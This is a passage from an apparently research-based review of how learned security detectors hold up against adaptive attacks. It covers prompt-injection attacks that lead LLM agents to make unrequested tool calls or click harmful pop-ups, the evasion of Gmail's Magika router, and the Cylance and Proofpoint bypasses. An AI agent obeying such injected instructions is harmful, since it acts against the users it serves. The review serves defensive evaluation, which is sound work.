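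The attackers also had information that outsiders might lack. When the search attack targeted a guardrail, it received the guardrail's confidence score as well as its verdict, and a commercial service doesn't have to reveal either. But this advantage wasn't essential, because competitors who knew much less about the defences still beat them.

The search attack and the human competitors tried the same 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the people, since hundreds might have tried a scenario that the search attempted only once. Only three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. An operator can't infer that a typical skilled attacker will always succeed, but a product with many users also has many potential attackers, and one success may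 be enough.

The rates can't be used to rank all twelve defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different attacks and different sets of tasks. They also left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because an attack on such a system was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They argued that these systems suit only a limited range of tasks and make agents less useful. Even so, the result would have been less striking than twelve failures out of twelve if they had included designs they expected to resist attack.

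Nasr and colleagues describe detectors as limited but useful because they can block unsophisticated attacks, and they don't conclude that operators should remove their guardrails. Unsophisticated attacks could be most of what a particular company faces, though only records of real attacks can show whether they are. The study is a much stronger criticism of the developers' original tests. For most of the defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but operators could learn almost nothing from those figures about how the defences would perform against an attacker who adapts.

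### Re-tests in 2026

Later studies mostly agree that adaptive attacks succeed more often than static ones, but the increase varies widely. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best static and best adaptive attacks on each of several defences. On a small language model, Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B the increase was only 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the defences that did best against static attacks, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded up to 50% of the time. These rates are much lower than those Nasr and colleagues found. The attacks may have been weaker, or small models may be worse at carrying out an attacker's instructions.

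*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes a guard for agents that load add-on skills. Once the guard was finished, its developers attacked the guarded agent with the same method and budget they had used on the unguarded one. In the most improved of six risk categories, the attack success rate fell from 43.3% without the guard to 8.3% with it. In the hardest category, it fell only from 53.3% to 43.3%. The attacker had just three rounds to refine each attack, so one with more rounds might do better.

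An average can also exaggerate how much adaptation helped the attacker. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use websites on a person's behalf, giving them pages with an innocent-looking pop-up whose button led somewhere harmful. An attack succeeded if the agent downloaded a file, typed into a false login page or granted a permission before the defence raised an alarm. The adaptive attacker was a language model that knew how the defence worked and could revise the pop-up over ten rounds.

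Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both for agents that see only screenshots and for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. But the original, fixed pages had already succeeded in 78% of runs with the first kind and 81% with the second, averaged over the same defences. Most of the defences had almost no protection to lose. Adaptation made a large difference only in these cases:

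| Defence | Agent | Fixed pages, % | Adapted pages, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Screenshots and list | 15.9 | 80.6 |
| SnapGuard | Screenshots only | 24.3 | 78.3 |
| DeAction | Screenshots only | 60.9 | 88.3 |
| ICD | Screenshots only | 36.9 | 69.8 |

SnapGuard's early success was partly accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on a page's visual complexity, and plain borders in many of the test screenshots triggered this check. Arp and colleagues found the same problem of spurious correlations in published detectors. An attacker who could change the background soon exposed it in SnapGuard.

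Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector called WARD on their attack pages. The attack success rate then fell from 91.5% to 0% for agents that see only screenshots, and from 87.0% to 0% for the others. The starting figures are for the fixed pages, so the researchers seem not to have tested the retrained detector against a new adaptive attack. The retrained detector also raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups with the first kind of agent and 77% with the second, up from about 1%.

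Zhang and colleagues had refined the pages against agents running Qwen3-VL-8B, but the pages also succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time on two other models with the same defences. A criminal could therefore practise on a private copy of one agent and then attack another without sending it any test queries. All three models are fairly small, and larger ones might detect more of the pop-ups.

### Stronger attackers change the result

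The most capable models resist prompt injection much better than older ones did. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind reported that fewer than 1% of attacks taken from a large public competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They asked whether this meant the problem was solved.

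They built an attacker from sixteen AI agents in eight teams. Each agent could test 20 attacks per scenario, 320 in total, and the agents shared notes and copied one another's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to make a model call a tool that had nothing to do with the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a task about booking a tutor. An attack counted as successful only if the details of the call were almost exactly right.

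Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best of the seven models tested. It resisted the attack in 87% of scenarios when the attacker was allowed 150 queries, and in 66% when the attacker was allowed the full 320. The other six, three earlier Gemini models and three models with public weights, resisted in 1% to 10% of scenarios when the attacker was allowed all 320 queries.

These figures come from tests in which Gemini 4 Argon also ran the attacking agents. When weaker Gemini models ran them, Argon resisted in all or nearly all scenarios for the first 150 queries. A tester with only those weaker models would have seen hardly any successful attacks and might have called Argon secure. Testers should therefore report which model did the attacking, and operators should expect old results to become less reassuring as better attacking models appear.

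The attacking agents also benefited from experience. In the main tests, they started with a fixed collection of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. In another test, they started with none but could save each successful strategy and reuse it in later scenarios. Within 150 queries, this reduced the resistance of Gemini 3.8 Flash from 34% to 5%. Testers who start afresh on every scenario may therefore underestimate an attacker who learns over a whole campaign.

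The results don't show how often an attacker could do real harm. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions because they wanted to measure whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, not whether it recognises danger. A model that wrongly records a blood pressure reading might still refuse to send someone's passwords to a stranger. The researchers also switched off Google's defences outside the model. In a separate test with those defences on, a version of the attacker running on GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. That attacker was limited to 25 queries, so the result is weak evidence of how a more persistent one would do.

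### When a defence survives

A defence may pass a re-test only because the attack was weak. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested fifteen intrusion detectors with eight kinds of attack, including projected gradient descent (PGD). Alatawi designed the attacks against one neural network, then tried the altered traffic records on the other detectors. PGD and two related methods succeeded most often, with median success rates across detectors of between 82% and 88%.

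Alatawi then trained a group of decision-tree models on altered records as well as ordinary ones. The attacks' average success rate fell to 3%, from either 41% (the figure in the abstract) or 56% (the figure in a later section). Seven of the eight attacks never succeeded against the new detector, and the other succeeded 27% of the time.

These were static attacks, however, because Alatawi didn't design any of them against the new detector. The training and test records also came from the same eight methods. A second model identified the method behind a record with 97% accuracy, so the methods leave recognisable traces. The detector may have learned to spot those traces, which another method might not leave. Alatawi also altered the numbers that describe network traffic, not the traffic itself, so some of the attacks may be impossible on a real network. Alatawi acknowledges these limits and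 doesn't claim that the detector would resist other attacks.

An adaptive test can also fail to provide evidence. *RAISED* (2026) tested its own defence against a published attack program that learns from its successes. For most combinations of model and defence, the program never had a success to learn from, so it couldn't improve. The paper states that a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and leaves the runs out of its results, though it could have reported them as a very low attack success rate. A search that gives partial credit for near misses, as Nasr and colleagues' did, might have made more progress.

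Combining detectors may help, but the evidence is limited. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) attacked prompt-shield, his own open-source collection of detectors. An attacker who knew how one detector worked reduced the number of attacks it caught from 19 of 20 to none. In another test, the full collection caught all 20 messages designed to get past a different detector, but an attacker trying to defeat the whole collection would have written different messages.

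Defences that restrict what an agent can do have done better so far. Progent checks each action an agent proposes against a list of permitted actions, so an attacker who has fooled the language model still has to get the action approved. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three groups of AgentDojo tasks. Static attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The researchers then wrote an attack aimed at Progent's weakest point, a language model that can add actions to the list, and it succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

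An adaptive attack that does worse than a static one is a poor test, because a real attacker would use the static one. Narisetty and colleagues suspected that they had disguised their instructions so well that the agent was less likely to follow them. They used a single handwritten attack and a small language model, and in one of the three groups no attack succeeded even without Progent. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle. They call the result preliminary and say a stronger attack might still succeed.

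With Progent in place, the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack fell from 45% to about 27%, and each task needed roughly fifteen times as many calls to a language model. An operator might accept these drawbacks for an agent that can transfer money but not for one that only summarises documents.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer success, though for a defence with a narrower job. The researchers put secrets in a language model's instructions and had an AI attacker try to extract them, changing its strategy over hundreds of rounds. They tested nine sets of defences with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result suggests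 a low success rate only for attacks like those in the test.

The filter probably did well because the operator knew in advance which secrets to look for. Its rule was close to a ban on listed phrases, which Amer and colleagues proved a guard can enforce exactly. An attacker might still get a secret out in encoded form or one letter at a time if the filter doesn't check for this. Most guardrails are harder to get right because nobody can list every harmful request.

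## Deployed products and recorded attacks

Most of the researchers so far attacked detectors that they had trained or set up themselves, so an operator might hope that a working product would do better. Published attacks on working products are rarer. The most informative one concerns Gmail, where Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, attacked part of the system that checks attachments for malware. The team worked at Google and Google DeepMind, and Gmail gave them permission in advance. (Two of them, Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, also took part in the separate re-test of twelve language-model defences.)

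### How Gmail routes an attachment

The most thorough malware scanners take too much time and computing power to run on every file, so Gmail scans in stages. A quick check first looks for signatures, or recognisable traces of known malware. If it finds none, one or more routers identify the file's type and send the file to a scanner for that type. A scanner for Windows programs isn't built to find malicious PDFs, so an attacker who tricks the router into misidentifying a malicious PDF may avoid the PDF scanner.

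One of the routers is Magika, a neural network that Google also publishes for anyone to use. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, and estimates how likely the file is to belong to each of 113 types. Google reported that Magika identified file types 12% better, by F₁ score, than the company's earlier rules, and that this allowed specialised AI scanners to examine 11% more files.

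Those figures describe ordinary files. Magika's developers said they hadn't designed it to resist attack and invited people to look for inputs that fooled it. Gmail's engineers added it to their existing routers anyway because it was more accurate on many important file types. For those types, Gmail came to depend on Magika's resistance to attack, which nobody had claimed it had. Google described this use of Magika in February 2024, about twenty months before the study appeared. Google may have run private tests in between, but if so, the weakness that the researchers found was still there afterwards.

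### Evading the router and evading Gmail

The researchers sent several files through Gmail, which treated them much as the public copy of Magika did. The two copies in fact had identical parameters, so anyone who downloaded Magika had white-box access to one part of Gmail's defences.

To exploit this, the researchers adapted a gradient-based attack designed for language models. It finds the bytes with the most influence on Magika's answer, tries new values for them and keeps the best. At first, the researchers ignored whether the altered files would still open. Under that condition, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify about 90% of the files in a collection with ten of each type.

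A real attacker needs a file that still works. A PDF, for example, typically has to begin with a marker such as "%PDF-1.5" so that the computer can open it. But most formats also contain bytes that can be changed without breaking the file, such as comments in a JavaScript program or the names of files inside a ZIP archive. The researchers repeated the attack on seven common formats, changing only bytes of this kind. They succeeded 90% of the time when they changed up to 13 bytes, which is less than 1% of what Magika reads, and every time when there was no limit. If these files came from the same collection, though, the test covered only about 70 files.

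An attack counted as successful here if Magika named the wrong file type, whether or not malware reached an inbox. The researchers tested the complete system in a single demonstration. They took a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't recognise and altered it to fool both Magika and older, rule-based tools for identifying files. They also removed ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail seemed to send any file with that ending to the PDF scanner, regardless of Magika's result. Gmail delivered the file to a second account that the researchers controlled.

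The 90% figure therefore applies to the router, and the study gives no success rate for Gmail as a whole. The demonstration would also be more convincing with a control. According to the paper, an unaltered file would have gone to the right scanner and been caught. But the paper reports no result for this PDF without the byte changes, and the researchers had picked it because other scanners missed it.

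The victim must also open a file that has no extension. The researchers designed their file so that Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, would still open it in a PDF viewer. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the victim to add the extension, which would make some people suspicious.

### Repairing the router

Google couldn't recall the copies of Magika that people had already downloaded, so the researchers looked for a private version different enough that attacks designed on the public one wouldn't work on Gmail. They assumed an attacker who knows the design and training method, can gather similar files and can train substitute models to practise on, but doesn't have the private model's parameters or any secret settings.

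| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain the private model from a different random start | With 10 bytes changed, attacks designed on one substitute worked 35% of the time; more substitutes brought the rate close to that of a direct attack |
| Give the private model a different network design | Fewer attacks carried over from one substitute, but a mixture of designs improved the attacker's results |
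| Read different parts of each file | The attacker passed 90% by training up to 4,096 substitutes |
| Train the private model on attacked files | It resisted small changes, but accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97%, or below 90% in a stronger version |
| Train the public model so that its gradients differ from the private model's | This worked against an attacker with no extra substitutes and became less effective as he trained more |

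The researchers then tried scrambling each file with a secret key before the network read it. They used one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally runs ten or more. Full encryption would make every file look random, so the network could learn nothing. A single round leaves enough of a pattern for the network to recognise file types, but an attacker without the key can't easily predict what changing a byte will do. The scrambling adds less than a millionth of a second per file.

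An attacker who trained 512 substitute models with different keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded against this version 20% of the time. Google added the fix to Gmail, and the researchers report that their original attacks no longer work there.

The results before the repair (90% with 13 bytes) and after it (20% with 50 bytes) are not directly comparable, because the first attacker had Gmail's actual model and the second had only imitations. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the private model and its key could still succeed, and that many queries to the live system might also be enough.

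A malware author also has no reason to stop at fifty bytes, because nobody looks at the bytes in a PDF comment. The researchers found that most common formats have room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes near the start of the file. Changing many bytes, even at random, can still fool the repaired router. The repair achieves its purpose, which was to remove the advantage Google gave attackers by publishing the model, but it doesn't mean that four out of five determined attackers will fail.

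### Earlier attacks on commercial products

In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, published a way to bypass CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network and was made by Cylance, which BlackBerry owned by then. The network relied heavily on strings, the readable pieces of text inside a program, and was strongly biased in favour of one computer game. Skylight's researchers added chosen strings to the end of malicious files. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, this worked for all ten leading malware programs of May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

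Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) point out in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that Skylight's attack was essentially the good-word attack Lowd and Meek had published fourteen years earlier. Once Skylight had found the strings, an attacker didn't need to rewrite the malware or know much about machine learning.

BlackBerry (2019) confirmed a problem but wrote that the bypass wasn't universal and affected one component in certain circumstances. In Cylance's internal tests, the bypass succeeded 50% of the time. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) put the publicly reported rate at about 85%, but considered the difference unimportant because an attacker would need little effort either way.

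The company began distributing a repair within three days. In a fuller reply, BlackBerry said that the parser now looked for signs of tampering, the model could detect when a few features had too much weight, and the engineers had removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, expected the repair to stop Skylight's strings but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this judgement on similar networks that recognise images, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes such attacks harder.

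BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, an independent testing company, to attack the new version. SE Labs altered common malware using Skylight's techniques and some others, and the product caught every variation, according to BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019). This is better evidence than a vendor's own assurance of a fix, but BlackBerry's summary doesn't give the number of files. An adaptive attacker would start by analysing the updated network to find which strings it now favoured, as Skylight had done with the old one, and the summary doesn't mention whether SE Labs did this.

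In March 2020 NIST added a weakness in Proofpoint's email filter to its database of software flaws. The filter wrote its scores into email headers. An attacker could collect these scores to train a copy of the model, then use the copy to write emails that would score well, according to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*. Each score gave the attacker more information than the spam-or-not verdicts that Lowd and Meek's spammer had.

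Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) offered customers ways to reduce the risk and pointed out that the engine, MLX, commonly works alongside a second scoring service. Raff and colleagues accepted this argument and rated the risk low because the attack left other parts of the system untouched. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry in a Spanish government catalogue of software flaws, also rates the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. They may all be right, but a second layer helps only against emails that it can recognise itself. A tester would have to send the specially written emails through the whole product to find out how many the second layer recognises.

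Google Chrome includes a machine-learning filter that checks pages for phishing on the user's computer. In 2016, Liang and colleagues reverse-engineered most of the filter's scoring rules and used them to alter 100 real phishing pages, all of which got past it. *SpacePhish* (2022) cites their work as evidence that phishers can evade learned detectors as well as blocklists. Google has since added a convolutional network that classifies pages by their appearance. Because the detector still runs in the browser, attackers can test as many pages as they like without Google seeing them.

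All four products gave outsiders something to study: a public model, an antivirus program sold to home users, a browser filter or a score in every email. That made them easier for researchers to test, and probably easier to attack than most. A detector that runs only on its owner's servers may have no published failures because it is strong or because no outsider has been able to examine it.

### What real attackers do

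Researchers found these weaknesses, and their reports don't show that criminals had used them. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and security companies asked whether criminals attack models the way researchers do. They collected 100 "evasive" phishing pages and analysed a 2021 contest in which people tried to get phishing pages past machine-learning detectors. The team couldn't identify any real attacker who had calculated gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026).

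Phishers do evade learned detectors, but with simpler methods. Two members of the team, Hyrum Anderson and Kevin Roundy, described eleven of the phishers' tactics in a 2023 talk, which Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* summarises. Some detectors, for example, look for a bank's logo on a page that doesn't belong to the bank. A phisher can defeat them by leaving the logo out, at the risk of making the page less convincing. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, by Yuan, Hao and colleagues, also cites analyses of real pages as evidence that learned phishing detectors can be evaded.

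This is a good reason to change which attacks testers use. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already questioned whether the usual laboratory test with slightly altered inputs matches the threats to deployed systems. But testing should continue, because a page without a logo is as much an evasion as one optimised with gradients, and an operator needs to know whether the detector can catch it.

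Some attackers avoid the model altogether. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied phishing messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months. All of the messages had passed every security layer the companies used. The researchers had to build a tool to get around cloaking, in which a website shows its phishing page to the intended victim and something harmless to anyone else. Making a model more robust doesn't help if it never receives the harmful page, and only a test of the whole system would reveal this problem.

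Those messages are known only because somebody recognised them as phishing. The study can't include messages that fooled both the filters and the recipient, which do the most harm. It also can't give the filters' failure rate, which would require a count of the phishing messages they blocked.

MITRE ATLAS is the closest thing to a public register of attacks on AI systems, and its case studies include the Cylance bypass. In 2023 Raff and colleagues selected cases from it, added some prominent academic attacks and examined eight in detail. Three were academic demonstrations: copying a translation service by querying it, defeating face recognition with a printed patch on a hat, and fooling a voice-verification system with a specially designed sound. Three others involved weaknesses that outsiders had found and reported: the Cylance and Proofpoint cases, and a badly configured server that exposed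 a face-recognition company's code and training data. The seventh was Google's accusation that Microsoft had copied its search results, which Microsoft denied.

Only the eighth case was plainly a crime. Fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government face-recognition check for tax invoices, and took $77 million. They didn't need to compute the model's gradients to do this. Raff and colleagues thought that fingerprints, or a cryptographic key issued in person, would have done more to prevent the theft than a better face-recognition model.

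Only one of the eight cases was a crime, partly because of how the cases were selected. Raff and colleagues left out attacks that people had carried out by hand, such as the one in which Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. If real attackers mostly use simple methods, this rule excludes many of the incidents that an operator should worry about. The review also predates most attacks on language-model agents.

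### Whether robust models are worth the cost

Raff and colleagues concluded from the scarcity of real attacks that most companies shouldn't spend money on making their models robust. A robust model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training one can take a hundred to over a thousand times as much computation.

They supported this with a simple calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that a company loses by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose every attack defeats the ordinary model, while the robust model is wrong equally often on attacks and on other inputs. The two error rates are then:

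ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p

robust model: 1 − A + z

The robust model makes fewer mistakes than the ordinary one if z, the accuracy it gives up, is less than p × A, where p is the share of inputs that are attacks and A is the ordinary model's accuracy. If A is 95% and p is 1%, the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate to be worth having, even if it costs nothing to train.

In the Gmail study, training Magika on attacked files lowered its accuracy from 99% to 97%, so z is 2 percentage points. The robust version would make fewer mistakes only if more than 2% of files were attacks. It seems unlikely that one attachment in fifty is designed to fool the router, and Nasr and colleagues also decided against this defence.

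But the formula treats all mistakes as equally costly. Sending a harmless document to the wrong scanner does little damage, while letting malware through may do a great deal. If a successful attack costs c times as much as an ordinary mistake, the robust model is better when:

p ÷ (1 − p) > z ÷ (c × (A − z))

With c = 100, the threshold for Magika falls from one file in fifty to about one in 4,900. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudster moves a loan out of the lender's reach, and that this can justify a robust model. The calculation still overstates the benefit of robust training, because the version of Magika trained on attacked files failed almost every time once the attacker changed more bytes than had been changed in those files.

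One of their supporting arguments doesn't follow from the formula. They write that a robust model has the greatest benefit when the ordinary model is least accurate, and that making a poor model robust would only degrade it further. But the benefit is p × A − z, which increases with A because an attack does more harm to a model that has more accuracy to lose.

A more serious difficulty is that p can change. Raff and colleagues sensibly suggest estimating it by having people check a random sample of the model's decisions, but the sample shows only how many attacks arrive now. That number may rise quickly once somebody publishes an easy bypass, as Skylight did, and an operator who waits to see the increase will suffer the attacks that reveal it.

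Organisations can also protect models without robust training. Raff and colleagues recommend making a model harder to query, for example by requiring a credit card, and retraining it regularly so that an attack soon stops working. To prevent poisoning, they suggest cryptographic signatures that reveal whether anyone has changed the training data or its labels. These measures are often cheaper than a robust model. However, the signatures wouldn't have stopped the spam-filter attacks described earlier, because those attackers sent new messages instead of altering stored ones.

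Raff and colleagues also sort attacks by how realistic they are. They consider evasion realistic in a black-box setting or when the attacker has partial knowledge, but impractical in a white-box setting. They argue that anyone who can access a company's model could probably do more damage in an easier way.

The attack on Magika was a white-box evasion, and it was practical because Google had published the model. Raff and colleagues allow for attackers with such access. They thought a robust model was one of the few workable remedies for Cylance, since anyone could buy the antivirus program and study it. They also recommend robustness for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other people's products. Magika is such a model, so their advice conflicts less with the Gmail study than the title *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning* might suggest.

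They were probably too optimistic about attackers with partial knowledge. As reassurance, they cite an experiment in which attacks on unfamiliar models succeeded at most 33% of the time, against 100% with full access. The first row of the table of repairs shows a similar rate, 35%, for an attacker who practises on one substitute model. But that attacker could get close to the white-box rate by training more substitutes, so the 33% may reflect the attacker's limited resources as much as the value of secrecy.

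### Intrusion detectors

Network intrusion detectors are a better example for the sceptics. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that outsiders normally can't see a detector's verdicts, let alone its gradients, so they can't refine an attack by trial and error. Attackers also have to change real network traffic, while many published attacks change only the numbers that the detector calculates from it. Those numbers depend on one another, so making one packet larger to raise the maximum packet size also raises the average. The altered traffic must still cause the intended harm.

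elShehaby and Matrawy also found that regular retraining can make gradient attacks less effective, even without attacked examples in the training data. They don't claim that intrusion detectors are safe. Among the attacks they consider more practical are random changes to the traffic, which require no knowledge of the model, and attacks developed on a substitute.

A second 2026 paper by elShehaby and Matrawy, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, shows how difficult it is to turn this view into a good test. They trained about 2,200 versions of an intrusion detector and attacked them with three gradient methods. Small networks with one hidden layer, about 30 input features and a common component called ReLU did best. The heaviest attack succeeded less than 30% of the time against these networks, compared with over 50% against deeper networks trained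 on attacked examples. The small networks were also nearly perfect on ordinary traffic and quicker to train.

elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the benefit of ReLU to "gradient masking", an effect that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had worked around in image classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show whether the small network is harder to fool in general or only with these three methods. elShehaby and Matrawy tested only gradient attacks, though they describe these as "not particularly practical" against intrusion detectors and simple random changes as the most practical kind. An operator would learn more from a test of random changes.

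### Whether the model is the easiest target

Nasr and colleagues accept that criminals have rarely used gradients to attack real products, and give the usual explanation that there is nearly always an easier way. They argue that Gmail is an exception because making malware that can fool a specialised scanner takes expertise and a lot of work, whereas existing tools can fool Magika by changing a few bytes.

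Raff and colleagues had assumed the opposite about malware, writing that an attacker can evade all modern antivirus programs with packing, a cheap and widely available way of disguising a program's contents. If packing also works on Gmail's scanners, few criminals would bother attacking Magika; otherwise, Magika could well be the easier target. Neither paper compares the time or money the two methods would take on the same scanner. The Gmail demonstration doesn't show which method is easier either, because its PDF had escaped popular antivirus scanners before anyone altered it.

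The attacker might not need gradients even against Magika. Nasr and colleagues suggest that he could change bytes at random and keep the changes that help, using the public copy to score each attempt. That would be slower, but it would exploit the same weakness. A test with gradients can therefore be useful even when no real attacker uses them, because it quickly finds weaknesses that a patient attacker could find by trial and error.

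The two sides disagree about when a robust model is worth using, but neither opposes testing. Raff and colleagues recommend that companies most at risk list their models and assess which attacks each one might face. They thought that a more thorough red-team analysis and changes to the surrounding system could have been enough in most of the cases they reviewed. Nasr and colleagues aimed only to make Magika strong enough that it was no longer the weakest part of Gmail's defences. Under either policy, an operator must first find out which part of its system is weakest.

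### Why missing records are weak evidence

If attacks on models were common and successful, some would probably have come to light. Apruzzese and colleagues found no criminals who calculate gradients, which is fair evidence that such attacks weren't widespread when they looked, especially as the team included people from security companies. It is much weaker evidence against rare, carefully targeted attacks.

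A successful evasion doesn't set off an alarm. Someone may later discover the malware, but they can't tell from the file alone how it got past the detector. If the attack on Gmail had been real, an investigator would have found a malicious PDF with a few odd bytes in a place that PDF readers ignore. To recognise an attack on Magika, the investigator would have to know that Gmail used such a router and run the file through it. A company that worked this out might still prefer not to publish it.

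Suppose that someone recognises and publishes one such attack in a hundred. The chance that 50 successful attacks would leave no public record is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60%

If each attack had a one in a hundred chance of being recorded, 50 attacks would still be more likely than not to leave no record, so an empty record does little to distinguish 50 attacks from none. With 500 attacks, the chance of an empty record would be below 1%, so the lack of cases is stronger evidence against a large, continuing campaign. The one in a hundred is only an illustration. Nobody knows the real figure, and it probably differs between spam, which millions of people receive, and an attack on a single company.

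Past records also reflect which methods were easiest for attackers at the time. When attackers got in another way, the records don't show whether the model would have withstood an attack. As operators close off the simpler methods, or as software makes the harder ones easier, attackers will have more reason to try the model itself. Raff and colleagues likewise warn that if a company improves only its ordinary security and its models' accuracy, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

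## What organisations say about their own testing

Companies rarely publish tests of their own detectors, so public records do not show how much testing they do. Researchers have questioned the people who build and protect machine-learning systems, but mostly about defences, past incidents or AI tools in general. The answers are therefore only indirect evidence about whether anyone tests a learned detector by attacking it before an organisation relies on it.

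### Interviews in 2020

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), a team at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and ten worked in cybersecurity. At each organisation, the team spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Three organisations said they secured their machine-learning systems, 22 said they did not, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer.

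According to the paper's introduction, however, 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their systems. Perhaps someone mistook the number that answered for the number that said no, or counted the three missing answers as "no". The share is almost the same either way (88% or 89%). A bigger problem is that the paper equates securing a model with having the right tools. A company can own tools it never uses, or protect a model without special tools by limiting who can query it. Neither question covers whether anyone had attacked the model.

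The team left out start-ups and chose 25 organisations that had already invested heavily in machine learning, most of them in fields such as finance, health and security. Such organisations are likely to be more careful than average, so the share of positive answers would probably have been lower elsewhere. Even if the sample had been random, three positive answers out of 25 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

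Many of the security analysts expected the algorithms in Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch, which are free toolkits for building models, to be "battle tested" against attack because large companies had released them. That expectation is sensible for ordinary software, but a toolkit doesn't contain the finished detector. A spam filter's word ratios come from the customer's own mail, so a spammer can exploit them however good the toolkit's code is.

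Ten of the organisations rented models from cloud services, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. A provider can test a model it has trained, but usually not the threshold the customer chooses or the software the customer puts around the model.

The organisations also named the attack that would hurt them most. Ten chose poisoning and only two chose evasion. (The published counts add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could choose only one attack.) The low count for evasion is strange, because ten of the organisations were in cybersecurity, and spammers and malware authors use evasion every day. The question called evasion "adversarial examples", so some respondents may have thought of altered photographs rather than misspelt spam.

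### Attacks that practitioners reported

A larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), asked 139 anonymous practitioners about incidents. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said they had experienced a circumvention of their AI systems, but only five described an attack on machine learning. Of the rest, nine gave too little detail to classify, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary security problems, such as intruders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

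Even five attacks may be an overcount, because two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that the participants doubted anyone had caused on purpose. The other three were an attempt by job seekers to game a recruitment system, a vague report of models retrained to give false outputs, and sabotage by a partner company's employees. Those employees, who were labelling training data, felt threatened by automation and delayed or spoiled the work. A tester who considered only outside attackers would have missed the sabotage.

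The count also leaves out at least one attack on a learned detector. Answering a later question about privacy, one participant wrote that users tried different comments to see which ones triggered the company's abuse and spam models, then told others how to get past them. This is black-box evasion, much like Lowd and Meek's search for good words but done by hand.

One question in the questionnaire listed possible safeguards, including documentation, incident response and "security testing", and participants ticked those their organisation used. Grosse and colleagues analysed how many safeguards each organisation had, but didn't publish the share of participants who ticked security testing. One participant mentioned seeing poisoning and evasion during a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system.

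People who answer such a survey probably care more about the subject than those who don't. The researchers recruited partly in online communities, including one for a toolbox used to test models against attack. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they knew too little, had never encountered the subject or thought it irrelevant to their field. The answers also need some caution, because some participants reported high concern about an attack the researchers had invented, in which altered training data deletes a model that doesn't exist yet. Overall, though, participants rated it well below the real attacks.

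### Whether outsiders can reach the model

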